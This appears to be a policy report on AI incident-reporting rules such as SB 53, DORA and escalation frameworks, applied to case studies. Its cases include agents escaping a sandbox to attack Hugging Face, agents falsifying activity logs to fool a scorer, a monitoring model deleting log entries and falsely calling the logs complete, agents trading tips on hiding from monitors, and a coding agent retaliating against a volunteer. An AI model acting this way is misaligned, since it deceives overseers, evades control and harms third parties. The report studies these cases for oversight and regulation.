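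The statute's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the breach arguably took place outside any such evaluation, even though it happened during a test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. It also describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, which leaves out the deception category.

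Arnold and Llerena found the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most capability improvements. The breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries, and they considered it far from an event that would kill dozens of people. They concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report it.

At a California Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

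### What the August findings change

Snow spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. The evidence that some agents falsified their own activity logs largely settles the question Arnold and Llerena left open in July, because falsifying records is a deceptive technique in any ordinary sense of the phrase.

It is less clear that the deception was meant to "subvert the controls or monitoring" of OpenAI. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scoring system, and a company could argue that such a system measures performance and does not monitor anything. This distinction seems too fine when the agents altered the logs, because staff would also rely on those logs to find out what the agents had done. However, the agents got onto the internet by exploiting a software flaw, which bypassed a control but was not obviously a deception.

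The findings also strengthen the case on catastrophic risk. The statute's test is what the deception *demonstrates*, so the small amount of actual damage is not decisive. About 700 agents joined an attack on another company, and OpenAI did not notice for days. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the statute's list. Such behaviour would be much more dangerous if the target were a hospital network.

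OpenAI could still reply that the falsified logs and the attack were separate matters. Faking a transcript to get a better score does not in itself show that anyone is more likely to die. The condition also requires a *material* increase in risk but does not define the baseline. The increase was large compared with what OpenAI believed about its models in June, but it may have been small compared with other models that could already hack well.

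Given the August findings, the breach probably satisfies the first conditions, and the risk condition could be decided either way. A cautious developer would have filed a report, but a court might well hesitate to fine a developer that didn't file, particularly after a state official had said publicly that no report was due.

The reporting deadline would depend on which discovery made the incident reportable. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on July 20, so if that was enough, a report would have been due by August 4. If the incident became reportable only when OpenAI knew about the falsified logs, the deadline could have been as late as about September 10.

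Cal OES does not appear to have changed its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, which is true but does not address the narrower question of whether the agents deceived their developer. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach and may take a different view.

### The internal deception

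The internal deception fits the deception category better than the Hugging Face breach does. The model directly misleads the developer's staff by telling them the logs are complete, and its deletions defeat the developer's monitoring. Both happen during ordinary work. It doesn't matter that no customer has ever used the model.

The developer also doesn't know why the model deleted the entries. This should matter little under SB 53, since a false statement that hides missing records is deceptive in effect, whatever its cause. But a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could describe the same facts as a malfunction, and Cal OES would be unlikely to learn enough to disagree.

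The risk condition is again the difficult one. The model's job was to catch agents that break rules, and the violations it hid were minor. If it would also have hidden a serious violation, the risk of a catastrophe increased materially, but the minor violations alone can't show whether it would have.

The developer would probably have to report by May 28, 15 days after the engineer found the gaps. No other rule in force in the United States comes as close to covering this failure. NIST's definition of a control incident fits it better, but is voluntary.

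### The weight theft

The weight theft clearly does not count as a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe publicly how it protects unreleased weights from theft, but does not require it to tell the state when that protection fails.

Suppose a criminal group obtains the copy stolen in March and uses it to attack a hospital in November, injuring a patient. The theft would then have resulted in bodily injury, and the developer would have 15 days to report it after discovering the connection. Cal OES might not learn of the theft until more than eight months after it happened. The developer might never discover the connection, because it would have no logs from the stolen copy.

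This is the clearest case against a harm threshold, because the law requires nothing at the time a warning would be most useful, after the copy is made but before anyone uses it.

### The bioweapon help

The model that helps a user plan a biological weapon gives expert-level assistance, which fits the first item on the list of catastrophic conduct. The exception for information publicly available elsewhere does not apply, because the help went well beyond what the user could have found with a search engine. But there is no critical safety incident, because the user has made nothing and no harm has occurred.

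The 24-hour rule doesn't change this result, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. Even if the user were about to release a pathogen, creating an imminent risk of death, there would be no such incident to report. In the constructed case the developer calls the police anyway, as nearly any company would, but the state doesn't learn that the safeguards failed. The quarterly summaries wouldn't include this either, because they cover only internal use and this model is on the market.

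### The other failures

The remaining failures probably fall outside SB 53:

- The Medicare breach injured nobody, and the public accounts do not describe any attempt to deceive OpenAI.
- The small unintended actions include wiki edits in which agents exchanged tips on hiding from human monitors. That looks like deception, but a material increase in catastrophic risk would be hard to show.
- The espionage campaign took place before the law applied. It would not qualify today either, since it did no known injury and people directed Claude at the main decisions.
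- The psychological harm may include deaths, but a chatbot that is working normally is hardly out of its developer's control, and the harm did not arise from a single incident.
- The AI outage injured nobody permanently. Even if a patient had died, the developer would have to report only if "loss of control", which the statute leaves undefined, covers a faulty update.

### The computation threshold

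SB 53 applies only to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting a large training run into stages.

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation as

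C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data. A model with 100 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens would have used about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of California's threshold, and just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

Such a model can still be dangerous. Training methods improve, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, and the statute's count does not mention the computation used to create the larger model. The count also excludes computation used while a model is in use, so an agent that works on a problem for longer gets no closer to the threshold.

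In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) point to a case of this kind. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If such a worm put people in hospital, the model's developer would have no duty to report it unless the model was above the threshold. Even then, the developer might never find out, because anyone can run a downloaded copy of the model without telling the developer.

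The legislature acknowledged this weakness, writing in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. For now, SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

A large advantage of a computation threshold is that a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply. A threshold based on what a model can do would track danger more closely, but the developer might not know whether it applied until it had built and tested the model. To keep the computation threshold current, the law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, starting by January 1, 2027. This review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. A spokesperson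 for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but changing the incident definition would require a new law.

### The case for the narrow text

SB 53 is a compromise. In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener told KQED in July 2026 that the goal the second time was a bill that was meaningful "and that he [Newsom] would sign". He said he still thought the law was strong. In September he told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

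A narrow definition can also be defended on principle. A company that faces a fine for failing to report should be able to tell when a report is due. "Death or bodily injury" makes this clearer than "significant" or "serious", because a company, an official and a judge can usually agree on whether somebody died or was injured. The deception category is the least certain because it combines several disputed conditions, yet it is the only category that can apply before anyone is hurt and so provide an early warning.

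A second argument is that broad duties take engineers' time away from fixing the problem. This would be persuasive if the reports were long, but California's can fit on one page. Arnold and Llerena reasonably argue that such a light requirement can cover many more kinds of event, and that legislators can keep narrow triggers for reports that take more work. For many companies, the greater drawback is probably that a candid report could help a plaintiff. Confidentiality reduces this risk, but it does not protect a company from an investigation by the state.

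Cal OES's limited capacity is a better argument for restraint. The office also handles wildfires and earthquakes, and it must review every report developers file. If OpenAI had to file a separate report for each of the thousands of packages and wiki edits its agents made, the important reports would be hard to find. Letting developers group related events would solve most of this problem, but officials would still need the expertise to tell a minor escape from an alarming one.

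Arnold and Llerena object that under a law limited to mass harm, the government only learns what it already knows. This is slightly unfair, because a government can know that people died in a cyberattack without knowing that a frontier model was involved. But they are right about the larger point. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as starting with structured transparency to create an evidence base for future regulation, yet so far the best evidence about the Hugging Face breach has come from disclosures that OpenAI chose to make and an investigation whose limits it negotiated.

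The state also cannot easily check whether companies are following the law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that enforcement relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

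### Proposals to widen the definition

State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued on September 18, told the Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments to the law by November 16. One was to be a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported. The request implies that the governor's office thought the existing definition did not cover them.

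That item is worded to cover the Hugging Face breach and similar events. It would probably also cover the Medicare breach and some of the small unintended actions, depending on how the new definition treats attacks that a developer could have stopped had it noticed them. It would not cover the weight theft, because the thief is a person. It would also leave out the bioweapon help, even though the order's preamble mentions apparent attempts to use AI products to create bioweapons.

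Arnold and Llerena propose a broader change. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed. Either loss of control or deception would be enough to make an incident reportable, but neither would be necessary. They would also base reporting on what is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected event, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a failure of safety or security measures.

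This would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, the weight theft, the internal deception and the bioweapon help, and very likely the espionage campaign. But a developer can't easily judge what would change the government's understanding without knowing what the government already understands, and "unexpected" is no easier to define than "deceptive". To address this, Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the triggers by regulation, dropping events that have become routine and adding new ones. They would also give the agency power to investigate, since officials often don't know what to ask until after an incident.

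For most incidents they would accept a slower and lighter process, with a simple notice first and the details after the developer has dealt with the problem. They also favour regular reports on unreleased models, which would not depend on anyone deciding that a particular event was an incident. These reports would help with the internal deception, where it is mainly unclear whether the event was serious enough to count.

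*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, is more sympathetic to SB 53. It argues that governments face an evidence dilemma, because acting early may lock in bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. It says SB 53 eases this dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check them. The report counts how California sorts and prioritises incident information among the design choices that will matter for years, and says the state will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. This is a fair description of the problem, but California can't prioritise reports that the law does not require anyone to send.

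The agency's recommendations came out on November 18. They include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The governor's announcement does not give new wording for the definition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that current rules do not reliably lead to independent investigations, a gap that a new definition alone would not close.

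On December 1, Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that state agencies could prepare for new AI laws before they pass. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law. If Becerra calls a special session, the changes could take effect as soon as they pass. A bill passed in the 2027 regular session would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, two years after SB 53 did.

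## A test of escalation rules on ten incidents

Legislators who want to widen California's definition will have to choose which new events to include. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests one possible approach. The researchers, most of them from the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, wrote a rule for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied it to ten incidents. They assessed the law as it stood in April 2026, so the ten incidents don't include OpenAI's breaches that summer.

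### The eight criteria

An assessor works through eight criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes. *Escalate* means countries need to coordinate a response. *Alert* means they should share information or offer help. *Discard* means no international response is needed, though a national authority may still have to act.

1. Did AI help cause the incident? If not, the assessor discards it. If the evidence is unclear, the assessor keeps the case open and looks for more.
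2. Is the incident in scope? Some laws exclude military uses, for example.
3. Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone copied out the weights of a dangerous model, or is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct or stop a system? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has suffered harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor adds their harms together.
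5. Has the incident caused a recognised type of harm, and has that harm reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale? If so, the assessor escalates it.
6. Does containing the incident, or responding to its spread, require countries to work together?
7. Has it done irreversible damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that could have caused severe harm, and could the same failure occur at other developers or in other countries? If so, the outcome is an alert.

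The team started with 27 candidate features and rejected several that existing rules depend on. It left out the attacker's intent because responders rarely know it at first, though CISA's scoring system includes the type of attacker. It also left out the victim's sector, which critical infrastructure rules are based on, because a severe incident needs the same response in any industry.

### The results

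| Incident | What happened | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | State-backed attackers used Claude to break into organisations in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Sexual deepfakes | Users of xAI's Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak, some of them of children | Escalate | Combined harm and spread across borders |
| Exposed database | Security researchers got into the database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
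| Psychological harm | Hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week showed signs of mental health emergencies | Escalate | Combined harm and spread across borders |
| Retaliating agent | A coding agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe if repeated at scale |
| Alleged ricin plot | Indian police arrested a doctor and others; nobody established whether AI had helped them | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
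| Military targeting | Israel's army reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza, with little human review; the army disputes this description | Discard | Military exclusion |
| School shooting in Canada | OpenAI had flagged the attacker's violent conversations but did not alert the police | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Russian influence campaign | Military intelligence funded the mass production of fake news with AI | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
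| Poisoned training data | A linked network of more than 280 websites published disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe combined harm |

The rule worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI played a clear role. It worked less well on near misses and on harms that build up from many small cases.

### How much the test proves

Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, wrote the rule and judged the results themselves, so when they write that the rule "correctly" caught the deepfakes, they mean that it matched their own view. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently. In a stronger test, one panel would decide which incidents deserved escalation, and a separate group would then apply the rule without knowing the panel's answers.

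The team's own records show how much the rule leaves to judgement. The workshop paper reports that the espionage campaign triggered immediate escalation. A longer companion paper says the campaign met none of the conditions for immediate escalation and was instead escalated for severe harm to critical infrastructure. Anthropic did not name the victims, so that rating is partly a guess. The workshop paper also gives two accounts of the psychological harm, one in which its combined severity triggered escalation and another in which it never reached level 4.

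Two of the three discards seem to conflict with the rule. Nobody knew whether AI had contributed to the ricin plot, and under the first criterion, such a case stays open. The team discarded the military case because existing laws exclude military uses, but the companion paper states that every incident should go on to the third criterion, whatever its domain.

Ten incidents are also too few to estimate how often the rule is wrong. Even with randomly chosen incidents, a rule that misjudged one in four would get all ten right about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). These incidents were not chosen at random, and two belong to the same Russian operation. All ten had already attracted attention, so the test can't show how many trivial events the rule would escalate.

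The ten results apply only to the team's own rule. The team assessed the AI Act and SB 53 mainly by comparing the laws' wording with the cases. One good example can show that a rule with a particular feature will miss a particular kind of incident, but not how often the laws miss incidents or that the new rule would do better.

The study is therefore most useful for explaining why existing rules miss incidents. Gomez and colleagues identify four features that cause this: the rules require confirmed harm, assess each incident separately, use thresholds that nobody can measure, and treat continuing conditions as events. Gomez and Machado's shorter summary, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, lists only the first three and leaves continuing conditions for future work.

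### Waiting for confirmed harm

The AI Act and SB 53 mostly require a report only after someone has suffered harm, and the developer may never see that harm. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before anyone is harmed if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results.

Their model is the International Health Regulations, a 2005 agreement that binds nearly every country. Annex 2 requires a country to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing even one case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, or human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must report it if at least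 two of the answers are yes.

A similar list for AI would solve the reporting problem in the weight theft case. The developer confirms on March 9 that the copy is complete, so it would have to report by March 10, whether or not anyone had run the copy.

The theft suits this approach because a company can usually establish whether someone copied its weights, much as a laboratory can confirm smallpox. Assessors could more easily disagree about whether a model's help with a weapon was "expert-level". A fixed list also covers only the dangers foreseen when it was written, which is why the health regulations add the four questions. An AI rule would need something similar for unforeseen failures.

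### Judging incidents one at a time

The Grok deepfakes show why incidents sometimes have to be grouped. The team would rate the severity of a single image at 2 or 3, but millions of them together at 4 or 5.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial companies, has a working rule for such cases. Under a 2024 regulation supplementing it, individually minor incidents count together as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and jointly meet the criteria for a major incident. Most financial companies must check for such groups every month.

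If OpenAI had been under a similar duty in the summer of 2026, a review at the end of June would have grouped the agents' internet access in late May with the security alert of June 27. Neither looked serious alone. The review would have come more than a week before agents got into Hugging Face's servers. It would also have included the RubyGems packages and the wiki edits in the same group if OpenAI had known about them.

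This would have worked only if staff had recorded each event as an incident. It also depends on what counts as a shared root cause. "Agents from OpenAI" is too broad, because it would group unrelated failures together, and "the same software flaw" is too narrow, because agents can reach the internet in several ways.

Gomez and colleagues set a time limit for each of three types of root cause. Incidents count together if they involve the same technical component within about 30 days, a similar use or group of users within 60 days, or the same behaviour in different models within 90 days. The limits are longer for patterns that take longer to notice, but the team offers no data to support the exact figures. The rule also has no way to reopen a case if new evidence links two incidents after the limit has passed. This is a serious drawback when researchers need four months to trace an attack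 to a developer, as they did with RubyGems, so DORA's six months would be safer.

A developer can tell when its own model causes the same problem twice, but not when a rival's model causes it too. A public body would therefore have to compare reports from all developers to find patterns that span companies.

### Thresholds that nobody can measure

To follow the AI Act, a developer must decide whether its model has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer would first have to list all those obligations, decide what would infringe each one, and work out what an infringement would look like in its own data. A developer can't do this in the few days after an incident.

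They criticise SB 53 under the same heading for the opposite reason. Its numerical threshold for a catastrophe is easy to measure but misses a breach that harms 10,000 people moderately. This is a separate problem, because a clear threshold that is too high can be fixed just by lowering it.

DORA's thresholds are both measurable and fairly low. An incident is normally major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two thresholds, which include:

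- more than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for a service that supports critical functions
- effects in at least two EU countries
- costs of more than €100,000

The AI outage probably falls outside the AI Act's definition, but it would clearly be major under thresholds like DORA's, which don't require anyone to decide whether a disruption was irreversible. The model was useless for 11 hours to hospitals that relied on it for critical work, and 900 postponed operations would cost far more than €100,000.

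Numbers like these suit services that stop working. They would be less use for the weight theft, which interrupts nothing and affects no clients.

### Continuing conditions

The psychological harm has no beginning or end, so a rule designed for events can't easily handle it. Gomez and colleagues call it a *standing condition*. The harm always meets their test for spread across borders because chatbots operate worldwide. Escalating it every week would make escalation meaningless, but never escalating it would let the harm go unnoticed.

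One proposal is to borrow a method from finance. Banks expect to lose some money to fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. To do the same for chatbots, developers would have to agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then set tolerances. Their measurements aren't yet comparable. OpenAI counts users who show signs of psychosis or mania, while an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations measured "disempowerment potential", such as the potential to distort a user's view of reality. The study found severe forms in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and mild forms in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Moderate and severe forms became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

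Suppose regulators set a tolerance of 0.08% for OpenAI's measure of weekly users in distress, slightly above the 0.07% it reported in 2025. With 800 million weekly users, the number in distress could rise from 560,000 to 640,000 before anyone had to report it. If ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion weekly users and the rate stayed at 0.07%, the number would reach 840,000 without requiring a report. A tolerance should therefore limit the number of people as well as the rate.

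The method also treats whatever harm exists when monitoring starts as the baseline. That is reasonable for fraud, which banks have measured for decades, but nobody knows how much of the distress among ChatGPT's users the chatbot causes. A sudden rise would still be worth reporting, because it could mean that an update had made the model worse.

### Rating a weakened safeguard

The team's rule would probably miss the internal deception. The developer shut the model down on the day it found the gaps, so it had not lost the ability to stop the model. The hidden violations were minor, so the event was not clearly a near miss for severe harm either. SB 53, which the team criticises as too narrow, arguably covers this case.

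The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale offers a better model. It runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident such as Chernobyl, with 0 for events that have no safety significance. Assessors consider the effects on people and the environment, the state of the plant's radiation barriers, and *defence in depth*, the series of safeguards that should prevent an accident even if one of them fails. An event can reach level 3 for weakened safeguards alone. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain is rated 3 because it disabled several safety systems, although it released no radiation.

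To rate weakened safeguards, assessors ask how bad an accident could have been and how many safeguards were still working. They can raise the rating by one level if, for example, several safeguards could fail for the same reason. For the internal deception, the rating would depend on what the monitored agents could do. It would be 0 or 1 if they could only edit routine documents, but at the upper end if they could reach the company's model weights and the deceptive model was the only check on them. A higher rating would be justified because the developer does not know why the model deleted the entries, and so can't rule out the same failure wherever else it uses that model as a safeguard.

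The scale is a tool for explaining events to the public, and the duty to report them comes from separate national rules. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes a US example from 2024, when a nuclear company told the regulator that a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours. Secondary containment limits the release of radiation if a reactor melts down. The company had to report the failure even though nothing suggested that a meltdown was likely.

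AI developers would find such ratings harder to make. Nuclear engineers know which barriers stand between the fuel and the public, and have decades of data on how those barriers fail. An AI developer may not know whether two of its safeguards are independent, particularly if both are AI models trained in similar ways.

### A failed claim as an incident

Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a definition of an incident that avoids much of this difficulty. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a *national security case*, a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in that case.

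In the bioweapon case, for example, the developer would have claimed either that its model could not give a user much help with a biological weapon or that its safeguards would prevent such help. The three weeks of conversations disprove both claims. It would not matter that the user had made nothing. Ortega would give the developer 24 hours after discovering the incident to report it. The report would be due on June 23 if discovery means when monitoring flagged the conversations, or June 26 if it means when the biologists confirmed that the help was real.

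After the report, a government agency would coordinate any emergency response, for example by warning a likely target. It could later investigate the root cause, with access to the model and the developer's documents, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega models these powers on the regulation of nuclear energy, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, for instance, the US nuclear regulator placed at least two of its staff at every plant.

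This definition has an advantage over California's deception category, which requires a material increase in catastrophic risk but sets no baseline for measuring it. Ortega's proposal uses what the developer wrote before release as the baseline.

A developer could reduce its duty to report by claiming as little as possible, which is the obvious weakness and one Ortega acknowledges. An agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Ortega does not settle how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, and a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about that.

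The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, so it would leave out the internal deception and much of the Hugging Face breach. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too, and after the summer of 2026 there is little reason to exclude internal use.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a policy brief published in September 2026, Zaheed Kara of GovAI, a research organisation, recommends changes to the state and EU rules:

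1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to whoever runs it.
5. Specify what data developers must keep.
6. Test safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

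The first two would close the largest gaps in what companies must report. Covering near misses would require companies to report the bioweapon help. Covering internal use would remove the uncertainty in the EU's rules about unreleased models, so OpenAI's duty to report the Hugging Face breach would no longer depend on when GPT-5.6 Sol was released.

Better tracing of agents would help the victims most. If the agents had carried a reliable identifier, Hugging Face and RubyGems could have contacted OpenAI within hours. But an agent trying to hide might remove its identifier, and attackers who run their own copy of a model certainly would.

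Rules on keeping data matter because investigators often start late. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in August only because it still had records from June. A developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would have missed the breach and, under most current rules, would have had nothing to report.

Independent investigations would be the most expensive change. METR and Redwood Research's work on the Hugging Face breach is good evidence that outsiders find things a company misses, though GovAI notes that their work left important questions unanswered. EU rules do not require an outside investigation. Since no agency could investigate every near miss, "sufficiently serious" would need a definition, and a scale that rates weakened safeguards would be a good starting point.

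### Would wider triggers bury the serious cases?

The usual objection to these proposals is that officials would receive so many minor reports that they would miss the important ones. The hospital figures that Wei and Heim cite support this worry, since almost none of the reported incidents caused major harm.

Aviation offers the best evidence for the opposing view. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has averaged over 40,000 reports a year, more than CISA expects under CIRCIA. According to Wei and Heim, it regularly warns the industry about hazards and has turned up information that no other source had. Regulators generally can't use the reports to punish anyone, which encourages people to send them.

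Overlapping reports can be useful too. In a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that also came from other sources. If an agency received 40 hospital reports about one AI outage, even the last might add useful details.

The aviation system doesn't show that one office could handle both near misses and accidents. It is voluntary and separate from the channel for accidents, so a large number of near-miss reports can't delay the response to a crash. Few companies joined the railway version, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective, which suggests that people stop reporting if nothing seems to come of it.

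For frontier AI, the number of reports would depend more on the number of agents than on the small number of developers. OpenAI reviewed billions of agent runs to find its past incidents. If one run in a million were a near miss, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. Grouping them by root cause, as DORA does, might reduce those to a few dozen. Gomez and colleagues' near-miss criterion would reduce them further, because it covers only events that could have caused severe harm and could happen elsewhere.

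Officials also don't have to treat every report alike. A developer could send a one-page notice of the theft of model weights or the help with a bioweapon within a day, and report minor escapes by its agents in a monthly list. An analyst would then see the theft the next morning, even if the monthly list was long.

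## Which authority takes charge

Each rule has a *competent authority*, the public body that it empowers to receive reports of an incident or to act on it. The facts that determine this authority differ from rule to rule, and in AI failures they often point to different bodies.

### How the rules assign incidents

| Deciding fact | Example | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's sector | US sector policy (NSM-22) | Health and Human Services for a hospital, Energy for a grid operator |
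| The place of harm | Article 73 of the AI Act | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred |
| The developer and its market | SB 53; Article 55 of the AI Act | Cal OES in California; the AI Office in the EU |
| The kind of harm | US securities and consumer law | The SEC for harm to investors, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for unfair or deceptive business practices |
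| The kind of attacker | US criminal law and PPD-41 | The FBI for criminals and foreign spies |

In an ordinary cyberattack, the facts that determine which authority takes charge are easy to establish. A hospital knows its own sector and address, and it can assume that a person attacked it. But an AI failure can have a victim in Australia, a developer in California and an attacker that is not a person.

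SB 53 does not require a developer to be based in California, although OpenAI and Anthropic both are. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. From January 2027, a developer could therefore have to report one incident to offices in three states.

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check whether products on sale in the EU follow the rules. Which authority is responsible for an AI system depends on how the system is used. A bank's system normally falls to the financial supervisor, for example, and police use of AI to a data protection authority. These bodies can demand documents and order a company to correct or withdraw a system. If a company has built its system on another developer's model, the authority can ask the AI Office for information about the model, and the AI Office has 30 days to supply what it considers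 relevant.

### The division of work under PPD-41

PPD-41 avoids choosing one authority by dividing the federal response into tasks that run at the same time:

- *Threat response* deals with the attacker. The Justice Department leads it through the FBI, which gathers evidence, works out who is responsible and links related incidents.
- *Asset response* deals with the victim's systems. Homeland Security leads it through CISA, which gives technical help and looks for other organisations with the same weakness.
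- *Intelligence support* combines what the agencies know about the threat and finds the gaps. The office of the Director of National Intelligence leads it.

The lead agency for the victim's sector helps the other agencies understand what the incident means for the victim's operations. A federal agency or private company that suffers an incident manages the effects on its own work. Whichever agency hears of an incident first must quickly tell the others, so the victim doesn't need to know which one to call.

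This arrangement works well when the attacker is a criminal or a foreign government. In an AI failure, someone also has to find the developer, make sure it stops the agents, and establish why they acted as they did. No agency has this task, because none is responsible for the model. The FBI comes closest, but its investigators look for a culprit. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped the agents itself and asked METR and Redwood Research to study their behaviour.

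### Who could act on the Hugging Face breach

| Date in July 2026 | What happened | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 to Monday 13 | Agents spread through Hugging Face's servers, gaining administrator access in under 13 hours | Hugging Face, by removing the intruder; OpenAI, had it known |
| Thursday 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach and said it had told law enforcement | The FBI, by tracing the attacker; CISA, by offering technical help |
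| Thursday 16 or Friday 17 (accounts differ) | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe | The same agencies, still without a suspect |
| Sunday 19 | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and staff began shutting down the test within six hours | OpenAI |
| Monday 20 | The two companies connected the events | The FBI, by asking OpenAI for its records |
| Tuesday 21 | OpenAI announced that it was responsible | Any authority with a claim over OpenAI |

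The first 13 hours were shorter than any reporting deadline that could have applied to Hugging Face. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the attack involved roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or almost five a minute. Only the victim and the developer could have responded at that speed.

For the following week, the FBI had the strongest claim to take charge. Hugging Face had contacted it before OpenAI realised that its own models were involved, according to The Decoder. The FBI can obtain company records with a subpoena or a warrant. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents launched the attack from an insecure application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's records might eventually have led the FBI to OpenAI, though tracing an attack this way often takes longer than four days. How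 far the FBI had got is not publicly known.

CISA could have helped Hugging Face analyse the attack. The company first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked its requests. It had to run GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines instead. An agency that gives technical help to victims could arrange in advance for developers to accept such requests from verified investigators.

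The other authorities had almost nothing to act on. Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker was using a developer's hosted model or a downloaded one, so neither Cal OES nor the AI Office had a developer to question. The AI Office also could not yet have forced a developer to answer, because its enforcement powers began on August 2.

The two companies eventually solved the case by accident. Willison reports that OpenAI found Hugging Face's passwords and keys during its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them.

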